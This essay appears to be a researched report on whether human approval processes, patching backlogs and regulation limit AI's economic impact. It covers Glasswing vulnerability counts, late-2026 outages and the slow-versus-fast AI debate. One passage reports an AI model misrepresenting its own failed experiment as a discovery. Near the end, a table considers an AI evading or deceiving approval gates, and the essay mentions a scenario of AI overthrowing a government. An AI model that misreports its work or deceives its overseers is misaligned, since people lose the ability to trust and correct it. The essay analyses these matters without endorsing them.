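AI can help enforce privacy rules without approving anything, as the system did at WhatsApp. The company had automated checks for only 15 percent of its privacy requirements, partly because teams worded the same requirement differently. One team might write "do not log a pair of numbers" and another "do not log sender and receiver numbers", when a single check could cover both. AI grouped the equivalent requirements and matched them to existing checks, and people reviewed the matches. Coverage rose to 53 percent. Once a person has approved a match, ordinary software can repeat the check on every later change with almost no extra effort.

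Software can also collect the evidence that reviewers and auditors want. Meta's system finds earlier privacy reviews that apply to a new project, so staff can reuse their evidence. At BNY, simple requests from outside examiners could once disrupt an analyst's work for weeks, but now take little time with AI.

Meta sets the amount of human involvement by risk. The AI acts alone on low-risk tasks, works under supervision on medium-risk ones and shares decisions with people on high-risk ones. For the most important changes, people lead and the AI assists. The scheme depends on reviewers taking their part seriously, but the paper reports that some accepted AI changes as if they were harmless and felt no responsibility for them. When such reviewers approve a change with one click, the approval is quick but involves little scrutiny.

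Automating approval also makes faster coding more valuable. If the bank cuts the payment rule's 16 days of review and waiting to two, the rule takes six days in total, four of them coding. Making the coding ten times as fast with AI then reduces the total to 2.4 days. That is 2.5 times as fast, compared with 1.22 times when approval was slow. A bank that automates approval therefore gains much more from each further improvement in AI coding, but it also has fewer people reviewing what the AI wrote.

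### Output per hour

If AI had made programmers far more productive and nothing had held their work back, the effect might show up in national productivity statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

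The figure does rule out the most extreme possibility, that each programmer delivered ten times as much value as the year before. If programmers produce 3 percent of the economy's output, that alone would have raised total output by 27 percent. Either AI didn't make programmers that productive, or most of the additional code never reached customers or was worth little to them.

The 2.1 percent growth in output per hour doesn't rule out a more moderate gain. If the same programmers had delivered 22 percent more, as in the payment-rule example, they would have added about 0.7 percentage points. The 2.1 percent could include all of that or none of it, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. Output per hour also covers farm machinery plants, restaurants and trucking firms, and it can change when companies invest more or cut staff.

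The figure also doesn't show whether approval was the obstacle. It would look much the same if banks were holding back excellent software, if they were releasing it quickly but customers barely noticed, or if most companies hadn't yet learned to use the tools well. Individual teams' records are better evidence, even when they come from companies with something to sell.

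## What happens when institutions rush changes through?

A bank can delay most changes until a committee approves them or until a quiet day, but a security fix becomes more urgent once attackers might know about the flaw. In 2026, AI models found flaws much faster than people could fix them, so institutions had to leave known flaws unfixed for longer or install fixes with less testing than usual.

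### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers had AI models that could find them. It gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft and Cisco, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, though banks and phone makers depend on them.

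By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of fixes for 97. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, republished those figures from Anthropic's public dashboard. The latest version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) has counts for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
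| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a released fix | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a fix tripled, even though the share with a fix doubled. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken, maintainers decide not to fix some flaws, and Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes.

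Many flaws never reach a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws. It had sent another 3,225 without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

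Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, they used a Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. These companies have paid staff and can change the code without outside approval. The low count for open-source projects therefore has a lot to do with who must write the fixes, and does not show that the fixes are hard to write.

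### Doubts about the figures

In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy about the data" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret. For findings it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a *hash*, a string of characters that is computed from the details but doesn't reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic didn't alter the finding after publishing the hash, though the finding may still not have been worth reporting.

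*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is harsher. It counted just 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, and only 15 new ones since early September. But most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so no maintainer could have acted on them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also pointed out that the 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, whereas the dashboard shows 629 fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the dashboard's total at 421 in September. The dashboard therefore gained 208 fixes in about two months while the ledger gained 15, which suggests that Anthropic was slow to update the ledger.

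Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms hold up better. Garrity, who writes for the company, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of findings as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced that service when the company had too few people to check its own findings.

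Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2 percent, but this covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. The true positives include real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. Even a real flaw may not justify an emergency change at a bank.

VulnCheck also counted more than 1,600 duplicates, which waste maintainers' time. Anthropic reports that separate searchers increasingly find the same flaws, so duplicates may also be a sign that attackers could find those flaws.

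### Released but not installed

Maintainers have released the 629 fixes, but Anthropic cautions that users may not have installed them widely. Mythos Preview found one of the flaws in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. The wolfSSL maintainers have fixed it, but a company that sells routers containing wolfSSL still has to add the new version to its own software, test it and publish an update. Each router's owner then has to install it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the fix may never reach its routers.

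Releasing a fix can increase the danger for people who have not installed it, because attackers can compare the program before and after the update and see from the changes where the flaw was. Otto (2026) reports in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* that Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, wrote that AI is better at this comparison than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose code is secret. Google has also described attackers using AI to work backwards from fixes.

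Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed a record 1,413 flaws, Otto reported. The update a year earlier fixed about 170, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. The November 2026 update fixed nearly 1,100 more and took the year's total past 5,100, according to Krebs (2026) in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the flaws.

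Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into one monthly package, so a bank could install one package this October, as it did last October, despite the eightfold increase in fixes. Testing is harder, though, because the package alters more code, and if one fix breaks the payments program, the bank generally can't leave out that fix alone. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports experts' warnings that such large batches strain the corporate teams that have to test updates before installing them.

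Few flaws lead to known attacks. By 10 November, software suppliers and researchers had catalogued some 95,000 new flaws in 2026. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had added about one flaw for every 440 of these to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. Of the flaws it added, 44 percent were in tools for managing computers remotely and in devices that connect a network to the internet. A bank can patch those systems within a day and leave its branch computers on the normal schedule. But CISA can list a flaw only after someone has caught attackers using it, so a bank that waits for the list will sometimes patch too late.

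### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. In 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in it, but nobody could turn them into an attack, so the bugs stayed unfixed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how the security company Calif built working attacks in 2026 with help from AI. One attack makes PHP run out of memory at the wrong moment. PHP can then keep half-prepared data and use it later, which lets the attacker run programs on the server without logging in.

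Calif reported the problem to the foundation that maintains PHP. On 20 October, before the planned announcement, a post about two flaws leaked on the forum Hacker News, and the PHP team released emergency fixes the next day. Deniz (2026) reported in *php2shell* that the official advice was to take websites down until the fixes were ready. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that there were attempted attacks from 17 October, so some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak.

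The NSA told organisations to patch immediately or go offline. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, described mass patching around the world.

Deniz's team patched more than 300 websites in 24 hours because it already had software that could upgrade its servers and a list of which PHP version each one ran. A company without such a list would have had to start by finding out where it used PHP.

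Old versions were a bigger obstacle. The PHP team issued full releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5 but none for 8.1 and older, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. For three of the older versions, the team published only minimal fixes to the source code, which site owners had to find a way to apply. The alternative was to upgrade to a newer version, which can break a website written for the old one. A shop whose website dates from 2017 and whose developer has since left therefore has a problem like the bank's with its ledger, on a smaller scale.

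Measuring how fast the whole internet patched is difficult. Censys updates its count every hour using the version number each server reports, but some suppliers of server software add a fix to an old version without changing its number. A server with such a fix can look vulnerable when it is safe.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the feared mass attacks had not come by 26 October. The flaws were certainly usable, since one researcher broke into an unpatched server in about 19 hours to win $2,000 in bitcoin left there as bait. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Either the rush to patch worked or people had overestimated the danger. The servers on outdated versions are a useful test, because many of their owners could not patch quickly. If most of those servers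 also escaped attack, patching cannot be the whole explanation. However, an intruder who steals data quietly might go undetected for months.

### A week of outages

Between 11 and 17 November, several large American organisations had computer failures. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Who said so | Security patch involved? |
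|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | Failure during a server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer | Microsoft | Unclear, since Microsoft did not give the fix's purpose |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Network malfunction | News report, no named official | Not mentioned |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None given | – | Not mentioned |
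| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug that affected internal hardware systems | The bank | Not mentioned by the bank |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | Apple | Not mentioned |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue | Marriott | Not mentioned |
| 17 November | NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | NSA | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

The FAA's failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, lists a router installation, apparently the FAA's, among the causes organisations gave for that week's outages.

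The NSA's outage is the only one that a named official has linked to security patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on work that followed October's PHP alert. He told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's network, had failed to restart properly after staff patched them. His account is consistent with the agency's own statement, because routine maintenance can include installing patches. But the outage came during scheduled work, 27 days after the PHP fixes, so the NSA may not have been in much of a hurry.

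The evidence about the banks is weaker. According to Stanciuc, three anonymous people told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. The executives reportedly told members of Congress that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. In its public explanation, JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. Both accounts could be true, since a rushed fix can contain a bug, but no on-the-record source links the bug to a rushed fix.

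The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said they had no evidence of either. Microsoft added that its failure did not come from AI or AI agents. These denials leave open the possibility that organisations had separate failures because they were all installing more fixes than usual. So far, only Clayton's account explicitly supports that explanation, and it covers one of the seven outages.

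Coincidence could explain much of the rest. Goldstein cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 40 percent of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic IT systems. With so many failures, some weeks will include several at famous companies. And after Microsoft's email had failed and aircraft had stopped taking off, journalists were more likely to report that guests couldn't sign in to Marriott's website.

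Microsoft's case is also a poor example of harm caused by haste. The company began installing the faulty network fix in the summer, but the defect didn't cause the outage until November, so another two weeks of testing would probably not have revealed it.

### Three times as many changes

If a bank makes 35,000 changes a year and 1.6 percent of them cause an incident, the average rate in the FCA's study, it has 560 incidents a year. If it triples the number of changes, the rate must fall to 0.53 percent to keep incidents from rising.

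| Changes a year | Incidents at 1.6% | Incidents at 0.8% | Incidents at 0.53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 560 | 280 | 187 |
| 70,000 | 1,120 | 560 | 373 |
| 105,000 | 1,680 | 840 | 560 |

Smaller changes fail less often, but a bank can't divide the additional fixes that come from outside suppliers, and often can't even read them.

Security fixes are only some of a bank's changes. If they made up a fifth of the 35,000 changes and their number rose eightfold, the total would rise to 84,000. At an incident rate of 1.6 percent, that would mean 1,344 incidents. Bundling fixes, as Microsoft does, would keep the number of changes lower, but each bundle might be more likely to fail.

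Rushing a change doesn't necessarily make it more likely to fail. Emergency changes at the FCA's firms failed about as often as other changes, but they were usually a small share of all changes. A bank that treats every fix as an emergency can't have its best engineers watch each one.

How long an organisation should wait before installing a patch depends on the flaw it fixes. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let patches "bake in", meaning the city waited to see whether they caused trouble elsewhere before installing them. Goldstein's view that organisations no longer have time for this is too sweeping.

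Suppose a fix has a 1.6 percent chance of causing an incident if the bank installs it today, and a week's testing halves that to 0.8 percent. If a break-in would cost 100 times as much as an ordinary incident, the week of testing is worthwhile only when the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below 0.008 percent, or one in 12,500.

The chance may well be lower than that for a flaw deep inside an accounting program that only ten employees can reach. It was surely much higher for PHP on a public website in the last week of October, when attackers already had a working method. The bank would have been right to install that fix within hours, or to take the site down while it tested. A low chance can also become a high one overnight if somebody publishes an attack.

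If a bank can't spend a week testing a fix for 1,000 similar servers, it can install the fix on ten of them, watch for an hour, and then continue with the rest. That would catch a fix that crashes every machine, as the CrowdStrike file did in 2024, but probably not a fault that appears only at the end of the month.

### Shorter deadlines, same checks

American authorities have mostly responded by demanding faster patching. When CISA created its list of exploited flaws in November 2021, it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix most newly listed flaws within two weeks and kept the power to set a shorter deadline for grave risks. The list is advisory for private companies.

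The authorities' warnings in autumn 2026 were more urgent. The NSA advised organisations to patch PHP or disconnect. On 17 November, CISA urged organisations to install a fix for a serious flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on. Calif had found that flaw with AI too.

Neither instruction removed the usual checks on changes. A bank that takes its website offline can still test the PHP fix before bringing the site back, although customers can't use the site in the meantime. The EU's rules for financial firms save time by letting a firm approve an emergency change after installing it. A reviewer who finds a problem may then have to ask the firm to roll back a fix that is already protecting customers.

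These demands give organisations less time to make a change but still leave them responsible if it fails. Managers may have to answer for a break-in if they wait or an outage if they hurry. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported warnings from former security officials and others that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Many power plants can patch their controllers only during a planned shutdown, which limits how quickly they can make changes.

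Private companies are setting deadlines too. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before making it public, and 45 days for less serious flaws. It argued that the old limit assumed nobody else would find the same flaw for months, and that this was no longer true. It will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and keep its seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

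Once a fix exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details. This could affect a bank that has never dealt with Anthropic. If the bank installs fixes only once a month and one comes out the day after its release window, the bank will install it at about the time the details become public. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix doesn't have to wait for the details.

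## Would these limits still bind an AI far better than any programmer?

If an AI could write a perfect fix for every known flaw within a minute, a bank would still have to decide when to install each one, and the owner of an old router might never install any. The same reasoning applies to other software, and it leads to a general argument about software leverage:

1. Large effects in the world require changes to systems that other people control.
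2. Those systems admit changes only through gates.
3. Gates move at the speed of human trust and law, however fast the programming is.
4. Beyond some point, therefore, better code adds little.

### Two versions of the argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. It distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, building products on it, people deciding to use those products, and reorganising whole industries. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in AI models doesn't immediately transform the economy.

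Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

According to the essay, delays are likely to be longest where errors can cause serious harm. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals therefore have good reason to insist on a long trial of the next tool, however well it scores in tests.

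Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues more generally that many limits on AI "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The words "and should be" make this partly a recommendation. Someone could agree that a bank should keep its controls and still expect the bank to drop them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists similar obstacles but expects much faster change. Amodei's essays *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* both describe an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The first essay discusses the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps when something else is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots (quoted in Marginal Revolution's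 *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024).

Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can do, which the online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises: experiments take time, some data do not exist yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws can't be broken. But he expects intelligence to get around most of these eventually. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, even with clinical trials and regulators still in place. So someone can accept nearly all of these limits without expecting slow change.

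### Starting a new bank instead

A programmer who can't get permission to change an old bank's ledger could start a new bank. If newcomers without old systems can displace established companies, large effects don't require anyone else's consent, and the first premise is false.

Two digital-only banks, Monzo and Nubank, provide some evidence because they grew without needing an incumbent to approve their code. Monzo started in 2015 and had a full banking licence two years later. By March 2025 it had about 12 million customers, more than a fifth of British adults and over twice as many as TSB had when it moved its systems. Nubank started in Brazil in 2013 and passed 100 million customers across three countries in 2024.

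But both took about ten years, and Monzo's share of deposits is much smaller than its share of customers. Its £16.6 billion of deposits in March 2025 was less than 1 percent of what British households keep in banks, which suggests that many customers keep most of their savings elsewhere. A much better programmer could have built Monzo's app sooner but could not have given the bank a ten-year record of looking after people's money.

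Regulators also limit how fast a new bank can grow. The FCA fined Starling £29 million in 2024 and Monzo £21.1 million in 2025 because their checks against financial crime had not kept up with their growth. Each bank had also accepted high-risk customers while under a restriction that forbade it.

The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A new bank controls its own ledger, so it avoids the legacy system and can choose a light approval process for software changes, as Monzo did. It still depends on regulators for its licence, on other banks to exchange payments, and on millions of people to move their salaries to it. An AI that could run most of a bank would make starting one cheaper, and many more people might try, but they would all have to apply to the same regulators.

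### Owners who open the gates

The second premise depends on owners continuing to require approvals. A bank may not tolerate a 20-day process for releasing fraud rules if a rival's takes six. Owners may also come to trust AI more than their own committees. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could leave most of a company's big decisions to AI. If a prominent defender of the slow view can imagine that, companies are unlikely to require a director's signature on a payment rule forever.

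Still, competition gives an owner reason to drop a review only if doing so saves more than the extra failures are expected to cost. Suppose that dropping a review saves a bank £2 million a year, and that a failure like TSB's costs £81 million in redress and fines. The bank gains if dropping the review adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of such a failure, for an expected cost of £810,000, but loses if it adds 5 points, for an expected cost of £4.05 million.

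The bank can't easily find out which is true by watching its rivals. Even if banks that dropped the review had a 5 percent chance of a failure each year, about 60 percent of them would get through ten years without one. They would look faster and no less safe, and others would copy them. So competition may lead banks to drop reviews they ought to keep, which is a problem for anyone reassured by the slow view.

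Institutions often restore controls after a visible failure. Amazon required peer review for production access after its outage. The Knight essay mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers that pause trading. Owners also can't remove some controls themselves. A European bank can't abolish independent approval just because a rival in another country has done so.

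So far, companies that sell AI complain that customers move too slowly. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said adoption felt "surprisingly slow" given what was possible. The newspaper pointed out that technology leaders have something to sell. That gives Altman a reason to want faster adoption, but little reason to call it slow if it were fast.

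### Can trust and law move faster?

The year-2000 repairs show how much an emergency can speed up institutions. Programs that stored years as two digits would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Nobody could postpone the deadline, so companies that had long put off work on old systems finally paid for it. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost to the country at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, roughly 1 percent of one year's output. Bank regulators set deadlines for finishing the tests, and Congress passed two laws, in 1998 and 1999, to reduce companies' exposure to lawsuits over the problem. Few serious failures followed, though people still argue about how many there would have been with less spending.

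The urgency of the Year 2000 problem brought money and attention, and it changed the law within a few years. But the repairs still needed testing, which GAO found was taking 50 to 70 percent of a project's time and resources. If testing had taken just as long, a perfect programmer who did everything else instantly would have finished the work only 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Many organisations also stopped other changes around the new year, so the rush to repair dates delayed other work. And programmers often left the two-digit years in place and taught the program to read, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. This was quick, but it kept the old system in use, and that program would misread dates from 2030 onwards.

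An AI trying to improve a fraud rule has no such deadline to cite, but it can earn trust by doing good work. BNY's plan to automatically approve tickets for teams without a recent major incident is a small example of trust earned this way.

How long an AI would need to earn trust depends on how many changes it makes. At the firms in the FCA's sample, 1.6 percent of changes caused an incident. To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI's rate is below a tenth of that, a bank would need about 1,900 changes in a row without an incident. A bank that makes 35,000 changes a year could reach that number in 20 days if the AI wrote all of them. Major changes fail more often, so about 800 successes in a row would show the same relative improvement, which would take an average firm in the sample 14 weeks.

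These periods are short, so trust based on a record could grow much faster than the third premise implies, at least for routine changes that show their faults quickly. But some faults take months to appear. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage had been in place since the summer. A bank also replaces its whole ledger perhaps once in 30 years, so it will never have 800 migrations to learn from. And because AI companies release new models every few months, the bank has to decide whether one model's record counts for the next.

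Persuasion may help too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their *Guide* that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest. But approving a good fraud rule is in the director's interest. An AI that can answer a reviewer's every question in seconds, and replay last year's payments to settle a doubt, could speed up approval without deceiving anyone. A sensible institution might respond to a very persuasive AI by giving less weight to its arguments and more to its record.

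The law changes more slowly than a company's own rules. But the third premise mostly describes habits that institutions formed when people wrote the code and mistakes were common. If mistakes became rare, many of those habits would be expensive to keep.

### How good can one approved change be?

Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if we also assumed that a better programmer could not make each change more valuable. A change-control process that allows one change a week limits the number of changes, but a better programmer could use the same weekly slot for something worth ten times as much.

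Many changes don't have that much more value to gain. If a bank has 100 frauds in every million payments and its rule stops 60 of them, a perfect rule would stop all 100, or 1.67 times as many. A change to a turbine can't save more fuel than the turbine burns, and physical limits keep the saving well below that.

Writing many versions and picking the best also has diminishing returns. Suppose the yearly savings from possible versions of a program follow a bell curve, with an average of £1 million and a standard deviation of £200,000.

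| Versions the AI writes | Expected savings from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 million |
| 20 | £1.37 million |
| 1,000 | £1.65 million |
| 1,000,000 | £1.97 million |

Going from 20 versions to a million multiplies the work by 50,000 and costs £600,000 more. The bank would also need a way to recognise the best version before using it, and for a fraud rule that may take weeks of live payments.

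The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. In a passage quoted by the blog Noahpinion, he compares raising it to making a ball rounder. At some point the ball is already so round that further work hardly matters. If Chollet is right, better code would add little beyond a certain point, even if the AI had every permission and approval it needed.

The argument is weakest where nobody knows the best possible result. Instead of a better fraud rule, a far better AI might propose a different way of paying that makes the scam impossible. The table's bell curve doesn't cover that possibility because it describes only versions of one idea. But the most valuable ideas also tend to need the most approvals. A new way of paying, for example, needs many more than a new rule.

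### When everyone says yes

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, discussed the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average and that employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Like the productivity figures, this can't show whether limited permissions or limited skill is holding AI back.

A better test would be to give AI permission to do everything and see what it still gets wrong. Epoch AI came close to this by trying AI models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch set the tasks, owned the results and was willing to hand the work over to AI, and no regulator or outside committee had a say.

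Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65 percent of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong and colleagues counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models.

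In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

The best models still could not replace Epoch's staff, even though hardly any of these limits applied there. Epoch is only one small organisation with unusual work, but its experience suggests that bureaucracy is only part of the reason adoption is slow. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but added that such tasks are only part of most real jobs.

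Limits of skill also change faster than limits of permission. If the two rounds are comparable, the leading Claude model went from 65 to 82 percent in about three weeks, and some committees take longer than that to approve a change. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on most first attempts, Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work.

Skill and permission also affect each other, because imperfect work needs a reviewer. If a task takes a person ten hours, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes four, each person can deliver 2.5 times as much. If checking and repair take one hour, each person can deliver ten times as much. If nobody needs to check the work, review time no longer limits output. The last few percentage points of reliability may therefore be worth more than all the earlier ones, which is the opposite of what the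 fourth premise predicts.

### AI companies set their own gates

An AI company that wants a model to rewrite its training software can approve the change the same afternoon. The company owns the code and the computers, sets most of the rules itself, and has no customer's savings depending on the result. If AI can improve AI, the first three premises give little reason to expect slow progress at AI companies.

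In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Some of the evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluation group that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that by August its Claude models led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February.

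Patel starts from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours in 2026. AI does best when it can check its answers, and AI researchers can quickly check whether a new method makes training more efficient. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) takes up one critic's objection that most of the work is defining a measure that captures what people want, and answers that good general measures exist, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything. The forecast depends on a narrow skill, AI research, producing general ones.

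Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil doubts that AI can keep getting much more research out of a fixed stock of computers and data, a physical limit that no one's approval would remove. Erdil also appeared on the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and its many simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

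According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks events could move faster still. He sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there could be an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to this kind of forecast in 2025 by arguing that self-improvement would not remove the limits outside the AI, and that researchers were nowhere close to achieving it anyway. METR's finding is evidence against the second claim but not the first, although a doubling in a year is far from a runaway process. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

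Patel's evidence comes from inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor's comes from hospitals, factories and offices, so the two sides are often describing different settings. AI research could speed up tenfold while a bank's change board still met every two weeks. That gap could easily last for several years, but not indefinitely, because each better model would also be better at earning trust, helping newcomers compete and finding flaws.

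Christiano's scenario is harder to reconcile with the slow view because an AI that overthrows a government acts without permission.

### Who has to wait

How much of the argument survives depends on who is using the AI, or whether anyone is.

| Premise | Cooperative AI | Criminal using AI | AI acting against its owners' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others control the systems | Mostly true, except in AI companies and partly in new firms | True | True, except for systems it already runs |
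| Changes enter only through gates | True while owners keep the gates | False for approval, true for a real air gap | False for any gate it can avoid or deceive |
| Gates move at the speed of trust and law | Largely true, but less so as its record grows | False | True only if it has to ask |
| Better code adds little | Often true | False wherever skill finds a way in | False wherever skill finds a way around |

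Amodei's essay mostly describes a cooperative AI, which would accept a clinical trial or a change board even when it could do without one. If it worked on a bank's fraud rules or a power company's turbine, slow approval would take away most of the benefit of its speed until the owners had seen enough good work to relax their approval rules.

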